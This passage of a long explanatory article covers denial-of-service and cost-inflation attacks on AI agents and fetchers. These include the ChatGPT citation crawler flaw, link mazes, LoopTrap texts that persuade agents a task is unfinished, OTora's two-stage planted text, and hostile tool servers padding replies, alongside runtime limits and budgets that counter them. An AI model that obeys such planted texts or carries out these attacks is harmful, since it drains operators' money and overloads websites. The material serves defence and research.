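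The rating is based on a high impact on availability, which 50 requests do not demonstrate. Most websites could handle 50 requests in a second. The rating is reasonable for a list that produces thousands of requests, if the service sent them as fast as Flesch expected.

Site owners would have found the traffic hard to block without also shutting out ChatGPT users. The requests in Flesch's log carry the name "ChatGPT-User", which OpenAI uses when it fetches pages on behalf of users. Blocking "Claude-User" would have a similar effect. CSO Online's *ChatGPT API flaws could allow DDoS, prompt injection attacks* instead described the crawler as one that collects data to improve ChatGPT, which a website could block without losing visitors.

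### Nobody answered the reports

Flesch tried to report the flaw before publishing it. He submitted it to OpenAI through Bugcrowd, which the company used for vulnerability reports, and received no response. He wrote to the security address listed on OpenAI's website and received a reply that the mailbox was no longer in use. He posted reports in OpenAI's code repositories on GitHub without success. He also wrote to the company's privacy and support addresses. The replies, which he believed an AI system had written, referred him to a page of frequently asked questions.

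Microsoft owned the servers that sent the requests, so he contacted its security team by email and through web forms. The emails went unanswered, and one form brought another apparently AI-written reply, which said the case was closed. Azure's network operators did not answer either. Cloudflare provided the gateway to ChatGPT's website, but staff at HackerOne, which handles its vulnerability reports, closed his report as merely informative and refused to pass it on.

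As of January 10, the date in the advisory, neither OpenAI nor Microsoft had acknowledged the problem. Dataconomy wrote on January 20 that OpenAI still had not done so, and SiliconANGLE published *ChatGPT API vulnerability could enable large-scale DDoS attacks, security researcher warns* (2025) a day later. Flesch then told CyberScoop that OpenAI had addressed the flaw. It is unclear exactly when or how OpenAI did this. It could have shortened the list, restricted who could send one, or withdrawn the service.

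The BIND flaw was handled very differently. The researchers wrote to a security officer at ISC, which alerted some of its customers in advance and published corrected software together with the advisory. A company that runs a fetcher also needs a contact for outsiders who discover a problem with it, including website owners who see unexplained traffic in their logs and have no account with the company.

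### Why this was an ordinary software defect

The ChatGPT flaw was in a conventional program that received a list and fetched everything on it. Any website with the same function would have had the same flaw. The attack didn't depend on a language model's decisions, whereas an attack on an agent can fail if the model refuses or stops once it has enough information.

CSO Online's headline also mentions prompt injection, a second problem that researchers reported in the same service. Flesch's advisory does not mention it. Prompt injection concerns the model, but the flood of requests did not depend on it, so training the model to resist hidden instructions would not have prevented any of the fetches.

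A budget for the agent would not have helped either, because no model requested any tool calls. An AI product may fetch pages in several places, such as its search tool, its browser and the part that displays citations. Each needs its own limit, or all of them need to send their requests through one component that enforces a limit.

The older remedies would have worked unevenly against Flesch's 50 links:

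| Remedy | Earlier use | Effect on the 50-link request |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum number of fetches per request | BIND makes at most four lookups per domain for missing name server addresses | With the same maximum, four fetches instead of 50 |
| Removing exact duplicates | BIND contacts each address once per attempt | None, because all 50 links were different |
| Storing copies | Facebook downloaded each picture address once | None, for the same reason |
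| Spreading fetches over time | Mastodon servers stagger their previews | Still 50 fetches, but a lower peak |
| Turning the feature off | WordPress owners disabled pingbacks | No fetches, but also no information about cited sources |

Flesch criticized OpenAI for not checking for duplicates, and he noted that there are many ways to write a link to the same website. To evade a check for exact duplicates, an attacker only has to change each link slightly, as Thapa did with Facebook's pictures. A useful check would therefore have to count links by website rather than by exact address, as today's per-site limits do. This is harder when many customers share one host, as they did on the Amazon server that held Ipeirotis's pictures. A limit strict enough to protect him would have slowed down fetches for everyone on that host.

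A maximum number of links per request avoids this difficulty because it applies wherever the links lead. An attacker can still send more requests, but the attack takes more work. If OpenAI had accepted at most ten links per request, 5,000 fetches would have taken 500 requests instead of one. OpenAI could have counted those requests and blocked the sender, whom the website receiving the traffic had no way to identify.

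## How can a web page keep an agent searching and fetching?

An attacker who controls only a web page cannot see what an agent does after opening it, but the page can still prolong the agent's work. Without giving the agent any instructions, the page can offer links that lead to more links. Its text can also mislead the agent into treating the task as unfinished. Site owners have used endless links against crawlers since early 2025. The evidence on misleading text comes from laboratory experiments.

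### Mazes for crawlers

A crawler that collects training data for an AI company works through a list of addresses, downloading each page and adding the links it finds to the list. A website that generates a new page for every address can keep such a crawler downloading indefinitely.

404 Media's *Developer Creates Infinite Maze That Traps AI Training Bots* describes Nepenthes, a program released in January 2025 by a pseudonymous programmer, Aaron B. It generates pages whose links lead only to more generated pages, and it deliberately sends them very slowly, which is why people call such programs tarpits. A site owner can use it to bury the real pages among worthless ones or to waste an AI company's computing power. Someone claiming to run an AI company said that a crawler could easily avoid the trap. Aaron B replied that, according to several million lines of his access log, even Google had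 not avoided it.

A similar program, iocaine, started as a maze of garbage and has grown into a broader defense against scrapers. Cloudflare's *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025) describes a more cautious version. Cloudflare generates the pages in advance, fills them with real but irrelevant scientific facts, and adds hidden links to them on its customers' websites. Only suspected scrapers receive these links. The maze also helps identify bots, since hardly any human would follow four links into it. Cloudflare prefers this to blocking because blocking a crawler alerts its operator that it has been detected.

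*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared an iocaine maze with an ordinary site that had the same page size and number of links per page. The crawl of the ordinary site ended after 395 requests. In the maze, each request turned up 4.37 new addresses on average, so the waiting list grew by more than three per request. When the researchers stopped the crawl at 1,500 requests, 5,053 addresses were still waiting.

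Some commercial crawlers go much further. In *Feeding the Crawlers*, Silvers (2026) set up a website for an invented company with practically unlimited pages and did nothing to slow the bots down. In five months, the site received a billion requests for 969 million different addresses, peaking at about 1,500 requests per second. Each page took only about 10 milliseconds to produce, but Alibaba's Qwen crawler overwhelmed the server at one point. An endless site can therefore become expensive for its owner too, and Silvers used donated computing and network capacity.

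Not every crawler gets trapped in a maze of generated pages. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues report that the public web archive Common Crawl stored 511 pages from the Nepenthes maze in six monthly crawls, about 85 per crawl. The archive may have requested more pages than it stored, and the maze's slow replies may have limited how many it could fetch. Still, the small number suggests that an ordinary limit per website is enough to get a crawler out.

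### What agents do in a maze

An agent looking for an answer has less reason to stay, because random text offers it nothing to pursue.

Silvers's figures fit this loosely. OpenAI's training crawler, GPTBot, made 150.7 million requests to his site, while the bot he lists as "OpenAI ChatGPT" made 9,274. However, few people would ask ChatGPT about a company that doesn't exist, so few agents may have entered the maze. Silvers also doesn't report how many conversations the 9,274 requests came from, so they could be thousands of brief visits or a few very long ones.

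The best evidence that a maze can keep an agent fetching pages comes from tests of agents that look for security flaws. In *WebMaze*, Zeng, Luo and Li (2026) built decoy pages that copied the structure and style of a real web application, and linked to them from among its genuine components. They tested three scanners driven by language models on 12 applications. Across 216 runs, decoys made up an average of 93.0% of the distinct pages that a scanner requested. Warning the scanners about the decoys and telling them to explore only genuine pages hardly helped, as the averages for the different scanners and models still ranged from 85.6% to 94.8%.

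These scanners had reason to open every page, because any page they skipped might have contained a flaw. An agent that needs one date or price can ignore most links. A research agent asked to find every relevant study is more like the scanners, and probably more likely to get stuck.

The experiment also doesn't show that the maze made the scanners work longer. Two ran for up to 20 minutes and the third for up to 100 rounds, so the maze mainly changed what they did within those limits. Two scanners also tried addresses from a fixed word list, so the model didn't choose every page. The remaining scanner, YuraScanner, followed only links on the page, and 88.9% of its distinct requests still went to decoys.

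Zeng and colleagues compared their maze, WebMaze, with CHeaT, an earlier defense that plants misleading instructions in a page's code. On DVWA, a practice site with deliberate flaws, scanners reached 92% to 100% of the vulnerable pages when facing CHeaT and none when facing WebMaze. As in the deep research experiment with the made-up criterion, content that looked like a normal part of the task influenced the agents more than planted commands did.

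### Making a finished task look unfinished

Most programs let the model decide when to stop. Xu and colleagues explain that some ask the model whether the task is complete, and others treat a reply without a tool call as the final answer. A program can instead rely on an outside check, such as a software test or a person's approval, but many research questions have no test to confirm the answer.

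In an early attack, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Agents*, told agents to ignore their instructions and keep repeating the last action. The failure rate of simulated agents rose from 15.3% to 59.4%, and an affected agent kept going until it reached its maximum number of rounds. The attack worked best when the command was in the user's message, which someone who controls only a web page cannot change.

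LoopTrap, which Xu and colleagues published in May 2026, gives the agent reasons to continue instead. The attacker can change one source that the agent will read and knows what type of task it has, but cannot see its instructions or alter the text during the run. The researchers wrote ten kinds of text in four groups:

| Group | What the text does | Steps compared with a normal run |
|---|---|---|
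| Progress | Reports coverage that is always too low | 2.51 times |
| Progress | Adds another phase after each one | 2.11 times |
| Progress | Describes the work as almost complete | 2.42 times |
| Psychological pressure | Poses as an official rule that requires more checking | 2.56 times |
| Psychological pressure | Warns that stopping would waste the effort so far | 2.55 times |
| Psychological pressure | Claims that experts consult more sources | 2.23 times |
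| Task structure | Asks for checks of the checks | 2.12 times |
| Task structure | Makes each sub-question depend on another, in a circle | 1.99 times |
| Reward | Praises the work and encourages more of it | 2.71 times |
| Reward | Gives the work a low score for thoroughness | 2.24 times |

They tested these texts on 60 tasks from GAIA, a collection of questions that require an agent to combine skills such as browsing the web and working with files. Each of eight models attempted every combination of task and text five times, for 24,000 runs in total. On average, agents took 2.33 times as many steps as normal when given the texts.

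The model mattered more than the kind of text. GPT-4o-mini took 3.50 times as many steps on average, but GLM-5 took only 1.31 times as many. These averages come from the paper's table, but its body text lists different models as the extremes, so the ranking is somewhat uncertain. Three of the texts made Kimi K2 Thinking finish slightly sooner than normal. Some of the models were old, including GPT-4o from 2024, and newer ones may react differently.

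An attacker can also influence the decision to stop from outside the page. In *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026), a tampered search component prolongs the search through the evidence it selects, and a hostile tool server can do something similar with its replies.

### Why open-ended tasks were more vulnerable

The fake official rule increased the number of steps to 3.58 times normal on technology questions but only 1.68 times on math. An agent can check a calculation by repeating it, and another source won't change a correct result.

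History questions were the most vulnerable. Praise, for example, increased the number of steps agents took on them to 3.71 times normal. An agent that finds a date in three sources could still find a fourth that contradicts them. If it reads on a page that its search missed an important archive, it cannot rule this out without looking.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it in isolation. Each subject area contained only eight to ten tasks, and the areas differed in more than how easily an agent could check the answer. The pattern also has exceptions. Xu and colleagues count scientific research as open-ended, yet praise had no more effect on science questions than on math questions.

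GAIA questions, including those about history, also have short, definite answers. A request for a thorough report, which the study didn't test, has no clear stopping point, so deep research products may be more vulnerable than these results suggest.

### Texts written for one agent and one task

The agents could often dismiss a fixed text because it had little to do with the question. LoopTrap is a program that writes a more suitable one:

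1. It asks the agent four easy questions, such as the capital of France, each with and without a planted text. The number of extra steps shows which kinds of persuasion work on this agent.
2. A language model writes three texts for the actual task, rates them and plants the best one.
3. If the number of steps doesn't at least double, the model studies the record of the failed run and tries again, up to three times per round.
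4. The program saves successful texts as patterns for later rounds.

The adapted texts increased the number of steps to 3.57 times normal on average, and to 25 times in the most extreme case. The best fixed text for each agent reached 2.61 times normal, so adaptation added about 37% more steps. This is the fairest comparison because the fixed texts' overall average of 2.33 includes texts that suited an agent badly.

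A model that resisted the fixed texts could still be vulnerable to the adapted ones. Gemini 3 Pro took only 1.74 times as many steps with the fixed texts, but 4.31 times as many with the adapted ones, the highest average of the eight models. Testing an agent only with known examples could therefore make it seem more resistant than it is.

LoopTrap at least doubled the steps for 86.3% of the combinations of agent and task. However, it had up to 20 rounds for each combination and needed only one success, whereas a single text on a web page has to work the first time. LoopTrap also used records of the agent's failed runs, which an outsider wouldn't have. An attacker would need to practice on a similar agent and guess what the target's users will ask. Guessing is easier for a page on a narrow subject, since most agents that open it will be working on related questions.

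In one pair of runs, GPT-4o had to find the two capitals farthest apart among the members of ASEAN, an association of Southeast Asian countries. When the planted text was fixed, GPT-4o ignored it and finished in seven steps, including three page fetches. The adapted text divided the task into phases of listing, measuring and verifying, and GPT-4o took 24 steps, including 13 searches and nine fetches. Search results kept mentioning a table of distances, but none of the pages it opened contained one. It gave the same answer in both runs.

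Those pages did not exist, because the researchers had simulated the tools to keep broken links and other problems on real websites from affecting the comparison. One result gave the largest distance as about 4,700 kilometers, although the capitals GPT-4o chose, Jakarta and Manila, are about 2,800 kilometers apart. On the real web, the agent might have found a distance table and stopped early, or found more sources that disagreed.

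### How the fetches add up

Suppose a user asks which apple varieties a county's orchards grew in 1900. The agent searches once and opens three pages: a museum's, an encyclopedia's and an attacker's. All three list the same 12 varieties, so the agent would normally answer now.

The attacker's page adds that its list is provisional and that four parish registers contain corrections. It links to all four but doesn't tell the agent to open them. The attacker has written these registers and all the ones they lead to. Each confirms a few varieties and mentions two more registers with later corrections.

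| Turn | Total fetches if the agent opens every register | Total fetches if it opens half |
|---|---|---|
| 2: the three original pages | 3 | 3 |
| 3: first registers | 7 | 5 |
| 4 | 15 | 7 |
| 5 | 31 | 9 |
| 6 | 63 | 11 |

The growth depends on how many new registers the agent opens for each one it has read. If it opens both, the number of fetches doubles every turn. If it opens one, the number stays at two per turn, so the total grows slowly but the chain never ends by itself. If it opens fewer than one on average, the chain soon ends. An attacker can offer more links if the agent opens few of them, but a page that cites 50 registers for a list of apples looks less believable.

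The two honest pages might make the agent suspicious. Luo and colleagues discuss research on false claims, where agents checked other sources and a single planted page often had little influence. The attack became much more effective when the attacker could add one entry to the results of every search. In the apple example, the agent repeatedly exposes itself to the attacker's content by following the links. After turn 3, five of the seven pages it has read are the attacker's.

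Most of these fetches go to the attacker's own website. Even if the last 32 links led to someone else's website, the attacker would have to serve 29 pages to cause those 32 requests. That is hardly any amplification against the other website, although the operator still pays for all 63 fetches. A single page listing 60 addresses on the victim's site could cause 60 requests after being served once, but the agent would have to find all 60 worth opening from the start, without new pages giving it reasons to continue.

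### One extra page that takes a long time to read

An attacker can also make the agent work longer without many fetches. In the ICML paper *OTora*, Li, Mu and colleagues (2026) planted a short text that made an agent open the attacker's page. That page contained material that takes a lot of reasoning, such as a math puzzle, and an instruction that kept the agent reasoning at length in later turns.

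The attack has two stages because agents often shorten cluttered pages before the model reads them. A long text planted on a shop's product page might be cut, but a short one probably won't be. The attacker can then keep the second page brief and tidy so that the model receives all of its content.

The researchers tested shopping, email and operating system agents by planting the short text in content the agents read. With only ordinary access to the model, they got the agents to open the attacker's page in 42% to 58% of cases. With full access to the internals of two open models, they raised this to between 91% and 95%.

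A shopping agent using one of these models, Llama 3.1 70B, then took 325 seconds per task instead of 30 and produced 9.7 times as many reasoning tokens. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the time rose from 18 to 170 seconds. The agents still completed their tasks about as accurately as before, so a user would notice the delay but find nothing wrong with the result.

The attack was less reliable when the researchers reused texts across tasks or models. With texts tailored to each task, both stages together succeeded against the Llama shopping agent in an estimated 87% of cases. Texts developed for one task worked in 31% of cases on other tasks for the same agent. When the researchers used the Llama texts on GPT-3.5 Turbo or Gemini 1.5 Flash, the success rate was 21% to 26%. An attacker who publishes one page for unknown visitors should expect results closer to these lower figures.

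OTora needs only one extra page fetch, so its main victim is the operator. But it shows that a short text can make an agent open an address the attacker chose.

Li and colleagues also tried two defenses on the Llama shopping agent. A filter that discarded seemingly irrelevant content lowered the attack's success rate from 87% to 48%, but accuracy on harmless tasks fell from 95% to 64%. Stopping runs with unusually long reasoning lowered the attack's success rate to 58% but also cut off 28% of harmless tasks. The researchers had written the planted material to fit the task, which made it hard to separate from legitimate content, and it spread the extra reasoning over several turns.

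## What does the extra work cost the operator, and can the spending be capped?

A hostile tool server can cause more extra work than OTora's single page, because it writes a new reply each time the agent calls it. Among the attacks of this kind that researchers have priced, the most expensive session cost a few dollars. Limits in the operator's software can keep a session to about ten cents, but they also interrupt some legitimate work. A per-session limit also does little against an attacker who opens thousands of sessions.

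### One reply, charged many times

In *Persistent Billable State*, the source of the token growth measure described earlier, Zhang and colleagues studied a tool that the operator had already approved. In the basic version of the attack, the attacker controls only the tool's replies. The user's task and the tool's name and description stay the same. When the agent asks for a document, the tool returns a plausible page with padding and a note that the results continue on the next page. The runtime keeps this reply in the conversation, and the provider charges for it again at every later model call.

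In a small test of this mechanism, an agent had to retrieve a document in three pages, and researchers added 400 tokens of padding to the replies. Padding only the first reply made each of the three later model calls about 405 tokens longer than in a harmless run. Padding every reply made the excess grow from 404 to 812 to 1,214 tokens. The excess disappeared when the runtime removed the padding before the next call. The agent completed the task in all eight sessions, so a user would have had no reason to complain.

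The main experiment used six versions of the attack. Most returned padding of constant, varying or growing size. One sent the agent back and forth between several tools, whose descriptions the attacker had also changed. Another prompted the model to write long analyses, because output tokens often cost more than input tokens.

### What 14,293 times means in dollars

The experiment covered 243 runs on six families of models. In the most extreme run, Mistral Large processed 14,293 times as many input tokens over the whole session as in its first call. In harmless sessions, the highest ratio on the same model was 26. Those sessions had a different task, so the gap between the ratios doesn't measure the effect of the attack alone.

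The ratio is also little help in estimating the cost without the size of the first call. The session processed 1.4 million tokens if that call contained 100, and 28.6 million if it contained 2,000.

The researchers could calculate a price for 78 sessions:

| | Attacked | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 69 | 9 |
| Average cost | $0.82 | $0.014 |
| Highest cost | $3.40 | $0.025 |
| Sessions above $0.10 | 51 | 0 |

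These are list prices without any discount for cached input, so the real bills were probably lower. The records of these runs don't include the maximum number of turns, so it is unclear whether the $3.40 session ended because the model finished or because the test software cut it off.

The comparison of four-turn sessions is better controlled. In it, the attack added at most 31% to the cost, and on one of the two providers, one version of the attack cost 12% less than the harmless session. Padding alone evidently does limited damage in a short session. The large bills came from sessions that ran for many turns, and the models differed a lot in how long they kept going. On Llama 3.3 70B, all nine sessions with the simplest attack ended within two turns, and their average ratio was only 23.

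A few dollars per attack add up if the attack is repeated. If 10,000 sessions a day used the hostile tool, they would cost $8,200 a day instead of $140 at the averages in the table, and the attacker would not have to send any requests. Real sessions could differ widely from these averages, but an attacker who controls a popular tool can run up a large bill even if no single session is expensive.

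### Why a larger ratio can mean a smaller bill

Three other experiments reached ratios between 16 and 658. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, a hostile tool server made the agent send several long requests before the server returned the result. *Overthinking Loops in Agents* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 14 extra tools whose replies sent the agents from one tool to the next and back to the start. *Clawdrain* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used a skill that required several rounds of pointless verification. A skill is a package of instructions and scripts that users can install in the open-source agent OpenClaw.

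| Source | Highest ratio | Metric | Baseline | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 14,293 | Input tokens | First call of the same session | Test harness with real models |
| *Beyond Max Tokens* | 658 | Output tokens | Same tasks with a harmless tool server | Simulated agent |
| Lee and colleagues | 142 | Input and output tokens | Same seven programming problems without the extra tools | Qwen-Code, a production coding agent |
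| Dong and colleagues | 16 | Input tokens | A normal request to the same model | OpenClaw with real billing |

An earlier version of *Clawdrain* reported a ratio between 6 and 7, according to Zhang and colleagues. The revised version reports ratios from 2.7 to 16.4, depending on the model and how much work the skill required.

The ratio of 658 compares 57,255 output tokens with 87. The ratio of 142 comes from a much larger total. With the model MiniMax-M2, the coding agent used an average of 6.5 million tokens per problem, up from 45,900. With GLM-4.6, the ratio was lower, at 101, but the total was 33.8 million tokens. If all of these tokens were uncached input at the $8 per million that Anthropic charges for Claude Fable 5.2, the GLM-4.6 session would cost $270 and the MiniMax-M2 session $52.

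Caching would reduce both amounts considerably, and Lee and colleagues used cheaper models. They also allowed up to 1,000 turns per session, and some runs ended only when their budget ran out. An operator who allows 20 turns per session could not lose nearly as much.

The costs that Dong and colleagues calculated from list prices show the same pattern. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest ratio, but the attack raised its cost by only 27 cents, from $0.02 to $0.29. Claude Sonnet 4.6 processed only about five times its normal input, yet its cost rose by 82 cents, from $0.19 to $1.01, and it failed to return the expected answer. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote a script to do the busywork, and its input stayed below three times normal however much work the skill required. The attack added at most 1.5 cents to its cost.

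Making the model less wordy is not enough to prevent this. Lee and colleagues tried a method that suppresses hesitation in the model's reasoning, but attacked agents still used up to 15 times as many tokens as normal, because the method shortens individual steps while the attack adds more of them.

Operators who run models on their own hardware don't pay by the token, but they lose capacity. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, the attack increased energy use by a factor of 100 to 560. A harmless job running on the same machines at the same time slowed to about half its normal speed. Other customers may therefore get slow service before the operator sees the attack's effect on any bill.

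### Retries and loose settings

Accidental overspending can cost far more than any attack session with a published price. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases from GitHub of agents overspending. One user lost about $2,150, the cost of about 630 of the $3.40 sessions. Khan searched for such failures in 21 projects, so the collection shows that they recur but not how common they are.

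Khan also catalogued related reports, such as requests for a missing budget feature, which brings the total to 110. The largest group, with 27 entries, concerns retry loops, in which an agent keeps repeating a failed step. A hostile server can start such a loop by returning errors.

*Agent-Fence*, by Puppala, Hossain and colleagues, compared eight agent designs running the same language model. Of the 14 kinds of attack tested, denial of wallet, which runs up the operator's bill, succeeded most often, in 62% of runs on average. In another comparison, looser settings raised its success rate from 58% to 81%. Turning off retries in two of the designs significantly reduced their exposure.

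The averages conflict with the paper's table, which marks only three designs as clearly exposed to denial of wallet: AutoGPT, CrewAI and Open-Researcher. By the paper's definitions, the attack should succeed against the other five in less than 30% of runs, or only with looser settings or optional components. Even if it always succeeded against the three exposed designs, the average would be below 57%. The success rate doesn't measure how much money each attack cost. The result about retries is more useful because it is consistent with Khan's incidents and involves a setting that operators can change.

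### Four limits before the next model call

Zhang and colleagues place their defense in the runtime, where it acts after a tool replies and before the next model call. At that point, the runtime can measure the size of the next call and the session's cost so far, and it can still block the call. The tool server has no control over this decision. The provider counts the tokens but doesn't know whether the task still needs the tool's reply.

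The defense combines four limits, which the researchers tested at three levels of strictness:

| Limit | Strict | Moderate | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt size: tokens per session | 20,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| Prompt size: tokens per turn | 8,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Context growth: added tokens from one call to the next | 5,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Repeated calls: consecutive turns with tool calls | 3 | 5 | 10 |
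| Repeated calls: total tool calls | 10 | 15 | 30 |
| Total spend | $0.05 | $0.10 | $0.50 |

The growth limit also compares the increase with the size of the first call. At the moderate level, it stops the session if the increase exceeds both 2,000 tokens and three times the size of the first call. The limit on repeated calls also restricts how many tools the model may call in one turn.

These numbers suit short tasks on inexpensive models. In the earlier research example, the first call had 2,000 tokens and each result added 5,000, so the fifth call would contain 22,000 tokens and exceed the moderate limit per turn. The full run of 20 calls cost $1.15 on Claude Fable 5.2 even with perfect caching, more than twice the relaxed spending limit. A research agent's operator could use the same four limits but would have to set them much higher, which would also let an attacker spend more of the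 operator's money.

### What the limits stopped

The limits stopped all 41 recorded attacks in replays at all three levels. This is limited evidence that they work, because a recording cannot adapt and any cap will eventually stop a long enough session.

The growth limit contributed most, usually stopping a session at its second or third turn. Without it, five of the six versions of the attack ran until the other limits stopped them at turn 4, 5 or 6, and used 4 to 15 times as many tokens. A single fixed ceiling of 20,000 tokens also blocked all six versions, but it let through 26% of the attack on average, compared with 5% for a slightly adjusted growth limit. An operator who wants something simple could therefore start with a ceiling and still avoid most of the cost.

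To test the limits against attackers who know the thresholds, the researchers designed seven sessions around the moderate settings. With all four limits active, the most expensive session cost $0.105. This was slightly over the ten-cent spending limit because that limit can only block further calls after one has exceeded it.

The overshoot can be much larger on an expensive model. A call that reads 100,000 uncached tokens and writes 16,000 costs $1.44 on Claude Fable 5.2. If the session had spent $0.49 of a $0.50 limit, that one call would bring the total to $1.93. Limits on prompt size and answer length therefore also determine how far a session can exceed its budget.

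In live sessions, the defense also stopped 23 of 25 attacks before the next model call. A provider's own size limit had already ended the other two. In a separate test with the software kit for MCP, the defense blocked all ten attacks, and all 20 harmless four-step tasks finished normally.

### What the limits interrupted

On harmless tasks of up to eight turns, the moderate growth limit stopped only 2 of 1,050 runs. But the moderate limit on repeated calls interrupted all 60 of the longer workflows (8 to 12 steps) at the sixth turn. The researchers then changed this limit to apply only when the context was also growing suspiciously. The new version interrupted none of the 60, although the spending limit still stopped seven.

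They next tried releasing money in stages. An agent started with a limit of $0.10, which rose to $0.13 and then $0.16 once the runtime confirmed that the agent had reached certain milestones. Neither the agent nor a tool could unlock money by claiming progress. With this schedule, agents completed 22 of 24 tasks, compared with 13 under a fixed limit of $0.10. The fixed limit had interrupted nine tasks, each after nine of its ten milestones.

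Sessions with the lower, fixed limit cost less on average ($0.099 compared with $0.113), but so many failed that each completed task cost more, about $0.18 instead of $0.12.

The experiment cannot show that checking milestones helped, because a plain limit of $0.16 might have done just as well. The order of the runs also mattered, since eight of the nine interruptions happened when the fixed-limit session ran first. Sessions that ran second could read more of their input from the cache at a lower price, so a dollar limit can stop a task on one day and let the same task finish on another.

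### Keeping, deleting or compressing old replies

Besides stopping at a limit, the runtime can reduce what it resends. Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of handling earlier tool replies: keeping them in full, deleting all but the latest, and replacing older ones with a short summary of their facts. They ran two versions of each of 12 tasks on two providers, with three tool steps per task.

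In the first version, each reply repeated the facts from the earlier ones, so the agent didn't need its history. Keeping the full history then cost 22% to 36% more than deleting it and 21% to 30% more than compressing it.

In the second version of the tasks, each reply contained a different fact that the agent needed later. Agents solved at least 10 of 12 tasks on each provider when they kept the full history. With compression, they solved 10 on one provider and 11 on the other. With deletion, they solved only two on each.

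The tasks made compression easy. They involved operations such as adding numbers or sorting items, so a fixed program could extract the relevant facts without asking a model. Compression is harder for a research agent, which often doesn't know which sentence on a web page will matter five pages later. The agent could have a model write the summaries, but that costs extra, and the model would again be reading the attacker's text.

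The savings would probably be larger in longer sessions, as in the earlier example of 20 calls. An agent could keep short notes with the addresses of its sources and fetch a page again if it needs the details. Keeping notes would lower the token bill, but fetching a page again could send the website another request, unless the fetch tool still has a stored copy.

### Few tool servers have limits

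Zhang and colleagues also looked for such safeguards in public code. They started with 3,830 repositories of MCP servers and related connection software, drew a random sample and examined the complete code of 95. Only 17 (18%) contained any safeguard from the four groups, though given the sample size, the true share could be about 12% to 27%. Of the 17, nine limited repeated calls, seven limited request rates, five limited size and one limited cost. Some had more than one kind, but none had all four.

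These figures are weaker evidence of how well agents are protected than they seem. The audit covered tool servers, but the researchers argue that the runtime should enforce the limits. A hostile server would not enforce limits on itself. The audit also missed limits that operators set when configuring a deployed system.

Still, the result is a reason for operators not to assume that someone else has handled the problem. The researchers reported the attack to the maintainers of the official Python software kit for MCP, who closed the report, saying that the application that runs the agent is responsible for limiting what goes back into the model's context.

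### Downloads that outlived their sessions

Besides tokens, an agent can use up memory and disk space. In *Autonomy Comes with Costs* (USENIX Security 2026), Luo, Dai and colleagues tested 20 popular open-source agents for ways to exhaust either one. The attacker was an ordinary user who sent requests through the agent's web interface. The researchers' tool, AgentDoS, searched the code for operations that store data, then had a language model write and refine requests to trigger them. It found 36 flaws in 16 of the agents.

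One agent could download files for tasks such as literature reviews. A 30-second limit on each download kept files to about 300 megabytes in practice, and each session allowed only about ten messages. But the agent never deleted the files, so an attacker could keep opening new sessions and downloading more until the disk was full. A 10-gigabyte disk, the size the researchers used when an agent's documentation named no minimum, has room for only 33 such files, so four sessions would be enough to fill it without exceeding either limit.

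Another agent, with more than 80,000 stars on GitHub, fetched every address that the model listed and loaded the contents into memory. Like the crawler behind ChatGPT's citations, it had no limit on the length of the list. It also did not check for repeats, so a user could have it fetch the same large file 1,000 times in one chat. The website would have had to serve the file each time, unless the agent ran out of memory first.

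Each agent in the tests had only the minimum hardware, so it was easier to exhaust than a large server would be. More memory or disk space would delay such an attack but not prevent it, since the files would still accumulate. The remedy is to delete files when a session ends, or to limit the total that all sessions may store.

### Caps on money

A spending limit per session also leaves the total bill uncapped. If the limit is $0.10, an attacker who opens 10,000 sessions can still run up a bill of $1,000. The operator therefore also needs a limit for each user and one for the whole account, both counted across sessions.

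An account limit can fail when several agents spend from the account at once. If ten sub-agents each check the balance and see that one dollar is left, all ten may spend it. When Khan reproduced this problem, the agents exceeded their shared budget in all 30 runs. They stayed within it in all 30 runs when the software made them check and reserve money one at a time.

Reserving money in advance also prevents the overshoot that Zhang and colleagues' spending limit allows. Before each call, the software sets aside the most that the call could cost, and it refuses the call if the budget is too small. Afterward, it returns any unused money to the budget. In 160 live runs, Khan's version never exceeded its cap.

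However, a cautious estimate reserves much more money than the call needs. Khan's standard method reserved about six times the actual cost on average. Counting the tokens exactly brought the reserved amount close to the actual cost but delayed each call by one to two seconds. Khan wrote the software in Rust, a programming language that can reject code that tries to spend the same budget twice. For a single agent, though, a four-line Python counter using the same estimates worked equally well.

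The method is less reliable for reasoning models, because the usual cap on output may not cover their hidden reasoning, which the provider also bills for. Khan recommends limiting the reasoning through the provider's own settings and using the reservation as a backup.

A bug in the operator's program cannot bypass limits that the provider enforces, but these limits cover different things. OpenAI's cap on completion tokens applies to a single call, so it doesn't stop an agent from making a thousand more calls. On Amazon's Bedrock, a cloud service that hosts models, a budget action can automatically revoke access when spending crosses a threshold, according to Khan. This stops the work instead of only warning about it. But such a cap cannot divide the money among several agents in one session, and it doesn't count what they spend with other providers.

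A provider's monthly cap may reject further calls or only send an email, so an operator needs to check which it does before relying on it. If attackers cause 1,000 sessions an hour at the average cost of $0.82, and nobody reads the email for eight hours, the operator spends about $6,600 before it is read. Even a cap that rejects calls can take effect late if the provider takes hours to add up usage.

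If the account has a hard cap, an attacker who uses it up shuts down the service for everyone. With a monthly cap of $1,000 and no other limits, about 1,220 attacked sessions at $0.82 each would exhaust it. A limit of $0.10 per session would raise that number to about 10,000. If the attacker is a user, a daily limit of $5 per user would keep one account to at most $155 a month, so the other customers could keep working.

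## Can many agents be turned on one website, and has it happened?

A limit on each run does little to protect a website that thousands of agents visit at the same time. If 10,000 agents each open ten of a site's pages, no single run looks unusual, but together they send 100,000 requests. An attacker could try to cause this by publishing an agent that many people use, by planting text on a page that many agents read, or by sending a message that agents pass on to each other. As of early December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of anyone deliberately overloading a website in any of these ways.

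### One visit per question

In November 2023, OpenAI introduced custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that anyone can set up with their own instructions and publish for others. Tao, Cheng and colleagues pointed out in *Opening A Pandora's Box* (2024) that a developer could instruct a custom GPT to answer questions normally but also visit a chosen website each time. Innocent users would trigger the visits, and the developer would not have to send any requests after publishing the GPT.

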